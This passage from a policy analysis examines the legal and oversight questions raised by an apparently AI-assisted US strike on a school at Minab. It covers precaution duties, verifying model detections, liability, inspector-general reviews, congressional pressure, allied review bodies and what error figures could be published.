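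The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. What is feasible depends on time, resources and conditions. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An attacker who believes a school is an empty barracks will expect no civilian harm, so assessing proportionality will not reveal the mistake.

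These rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard these provisions as binding on every state. Under American doctrine, an attacker satisfies distinction by acting on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. Most arguments about AI-assisted targeting therefore depend on what counts as reasonable.

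### Relying on an untested detection

Suppose a model has put 300 buildings on a target list in a region where nobody has tested it. If its precision there is 98%, six of the buildings are mistakes, but if it is 70%, 90 are. Without other evidence, a commander who doesn't know which figure is closer has little basis for a reasonable belief about any one building.

Five analysts who spend an hour on each building could check a random 60 in a 12-hour shift. If 12 were wrong, the commander would know that roughly a fifth of the list was bad. But even a sample with no errors would rule out only error rates above about 5%, which could still leave a dozen mistakes among the other 240 buildings. The duty to verify applies to each target, so a low average error rate does not excuse skipping an easy check. The same five analysts could check all 300 buildings in five days. In a July letter published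 by the U.S. Senate (2026), 25 senators said the government had planned the war for weeks. If so, it is hard to call five days of checking fixed sites infeasible.

The answer changes if a launcher is about to fire. A commander with two minutes to decide and one detection from a model untested in that area may have no better evidence, and the law does not require checks that are impossible in that time. Even then, the commander should know that the model is untested in that area, because software can display this.

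Commanders have always relied on informants and tired analysts whose error rates nobody measured, and the law requires verification of their claims too. But a model can repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets, and testing it on a sample of local images is usually easier than testing an informant. Better tools also make more checks feasible. Since Maven Smart System can now help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, a commander who has the system but skips that check will find it harder to defend the omission than one who never had the system.

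The duty of precaution falls on people who plan or decide on attacks, so it usually doesn't apply to the company that trained the model. American suppliers have further protection under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. A contractor can avoid liability for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. The last condition gives developers a reason to report regions where their models fail.

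### Legal views of the Minab strike

*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Iranian officials call the strike a war crime, while the United States says it never intentionally targets civilians. The American response addresses only part of the accusation, because an attacker can break the law of war without meaning to hit civilians.

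Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, testified in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. Nearby missiles would matter if a strike on the base had damaged the school. But Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit the school directly, and a fence had separated it from the base for about ten years.

Just Security's analysis treats the strike as, on its face, a breach of distinction, though a reasonable good-faith belief would satisfy the American test. It treats the failure to verify as a separate breach of the duty to take precautions. Relying on years-old data about a fixed building is "difficult to reconcile" with doing everything feasible when unclassified satellite images showed the building's new use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached the same conclusion about precautions in March. On the public evidence,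 the precautions argument is the strongest legal argument because it doesn't depend on intent.

The analysis also covers the order of the impacts. Three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second then struck. If officers could see the result of the first strike and still had time to stop the others, they may have committed a further breach. The Navy presumably has records of the launch times and any in-flight commands, which would help determine whether they did.

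A war-crimes conviction is much less likely. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge for attacks on civilian objects, and nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. According to Just Security's analysis, commanders are also unlikely to be liable for their subordinates, because that would require knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information. But the statute applies the "conscious disregard" test to civilian superiors and a looser "should have known" test to military commanders. Both tests require that subordinates committed a crime, so the analysis is probably still right about the outcome.

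It regards dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code as more realistic. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and culpably failed to perform it. CNN's report of ignored warnings would strengthen the case against whoever ignored them. General warnings that Iranian records were old are weaker evidence that anyone knew about this particular school.

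Article 92 applies only to uniformed service members, not to a civilian analyst at the DIA, an engineer at a supplier or a political appointee who set the timetable. Prosecutors could therefore charge a junior officer for a failure that built up over ten years in several organisations. Military lawyers review targets at each level of command, but Just Security's analysis notes that a legal review based on the same outdated label would not have found the error, and calls the failure systemic.

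Under international law, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even if no guilty individual is found, so the United States could acknowledge the strike and compensate the families before any trial. By early July it had not directly accepted blame, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). President Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us". In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

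### What the inspectors general have examined

The secret joint evaluation of Maven's integration, dated 10 February 2026, has one open recommendation, and the Department of War OIG withholds its text. On 29 June the office began checking what officials had done about recommendations from five earlier evaluations, according to its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). Two of the five concern quantum technology. The others cover Maven, the Chief Digital and AI Office's governance and purchasing, and the intelligence agencies' use of human language technology.

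The language-technology evaluation dates from August 2023 and is also classified. Its presence on the list implies that some of its recommendations were still open almost three years later. In that time, the military had adopted and then replaced Claude. The follow-up may show whether officials carried out the recommendations, but its stated objective does not include measuring how often any model is wrong.

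The inspectors have published much more about civilian harm. In May 2026 the Department of War OIG (2026) evaluated a 2022 plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions for reducing and responding to such harm. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. It had fully completed none by the end of September, the plan's deadline. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not assign offices to the actions until its December 2024 meeting, the last before the evaluation ended.

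Progress then reversed. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed large changes to the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army stopped funding a platform that would have recorded civilian harm incidents in a standard format. The platform had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025. Commands also lost or reassigned many of their staff who worked on civilian harm.

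The inspectors recommended a plan to comply with federal law on civilian casualties. The under secretary for policy said the Pentagon didn't need one and had already appointed the senior official the law requires. The inspectors replied that the law also requires that official to oversee a working policy. The Joint Staff disputed other findings, including the criticism of the steering committee, but the inspectors said the Joint Staff supplied no new evidence. Policy officials had refused to let the inspectors watch a committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress.

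A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence told The Intercept (2026) that the evaluation was a "whitewash" because it played down the centre's destruction. The centre's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The department describes this as a cut of about two-thirds, but its figures show a cut of more than three-quarters.

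The centre had been doing work directly relevant to Minab. It built a layer for Maven Smart System that added information about civilian life to the map targeting staff use. It also tested an AI assistant in a Scarlet Dragon exercise, where staff validated such information in 97% less time. This figure again measures speed, and the department gives no error rate. It is unclear whether Central Command had the civilian layer on 28 February 2026.

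The error in the school's record was years older than the cuts, so they did not cause it, but they did remove people whose job was to ask who might be inside a building. On the day the inspectors released their evaluation, the commander of the Iran war said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept. The abandoned platform could have helped to corroborate such reports.

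### Lawmakers and the Minab findings

Members of Congress have used funding as well as letters to put pressure on the Pentagon. In June, the Senate's draft defence bill included a provision that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026), which described frustration in both parties. The restriction would last until the Pentagon submitted its investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

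The 25 senators, all from the Democratic side, wrote on 13 July to ask for the full investigation, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing, all within a week. They wrote that, if the reports were accurate, the strike would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, when American bombs killed more than 400 people in a shelter in Iraq. The Pentagon told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing".

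In his letter of 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what procedures then trigger a review. These two questions deserve an answer even if the full report stays secret. If no procedure required anyone to act on the analyst's 2019 note, punishing individuals would not fix the fault.

The report had been almost finished for months by October, when the plan to withhold it until after the midterms became public, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* noted that officials could also classify the report, which would greatly restrict access.

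### Overseers in Canada, the Netherlands and Britain

Some allies give an independent body a standing right to inspect secret intelligence work. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can review such work in any federal department, including defence. The Dutch review committee CTIVD oversees the civilian and military intelligence services. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects how agencies use powers such as interception, and its judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive warrants. All three publish reports that leave out secret details.

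In 2022 the CTIVD, which oversees the Dutch intelligence services, reviewed their use of automated tools for searching open sources and found the legal safeguards inadequate. Like much of the work of oversight bodies, the review concerned privacy and lawful collection rather than how often the tools were wrong. Inspectors with access to the files could also have experts check a random sample of translations or detections, then publish the error rate without revealing any source.

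National overseers have authority only within their own country. If the United States gives an ally a set of coordinates, the ally's overseer can ask what the ally's analysts did with them but cannot inspect the American record of how they were produced.

Britain has a separate gap in how it follows up strikes. According to the charity Ceasefire, a summary report on British defence recommends systems to track civilian harm and allegations, formal investigation procedures and more use of open sources to analyse strikes. Without such systems, an overseer would have few confirmed errors to trace back to a model or a database.

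### What secrecy protects

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Disclosure can reveal a model's weak spots to the enemy, a precise account of a target file can expose an informant or a satellite's abilities, and witnesses may speak more freely to investigators in private. A US official also told Cohen of CNN that the DIA did not carry out its usual review because the Minab strike called for an investigator with no ties to the agencies involved.

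Cohen's other sources suspect a different motive. In 2025, a DIA review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The review leaked, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source said Pentagon leaders did not want a repeat. The sources are anonymous and the official's explanation is possible, but neither explanation accounts for why commanders still launching strikes could not see the lessons.

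Secrecy can also keep the public from knowing what an overseer is examining. In June 2026 the Department of War OIG (2026) announced an "Evaluation of a Classified Program" whose objective is classified. Such secrecy may be necessary when a programme's existence is secret, but it is harder to justify for Maven because officials praise it at conferences. NGA's inspector general published a short summary of the joint Maven evaluation, so the Pentagon's inspector general could at least give the subject of the open recommendation.

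| Figure | When to publish it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number of regions, seasons and sensors tested, without naming them | Now | Shows gaps in testing but not where they are |
| Share of building records past their expiry date, worldwide | Yearly | Shows neglect but identifies no site |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Yearly, as a range | Shows whether review works |
| Number of strikes in which AI found or ranked the target | After a campaign | Lets outsiders compare harm with and without AI |
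| Causes of confirmed mistaken strikes | After each investigation, without sources | Lets other units and allies correct the same fault |
| Recall by type of camouflage, and exact thresholds | Not while the model is in use | Would help an enemy hide |

The basic facts of the Minab case would be among the least harmful to release. Iran knows that the building was a school, and the press has already reported the 2019 note and the missing database link. The Pentagon could publish when someone last compared the label with an image, whether the file carried a warning, and who had the authority to override it, without helping an enemy hide a launcher.
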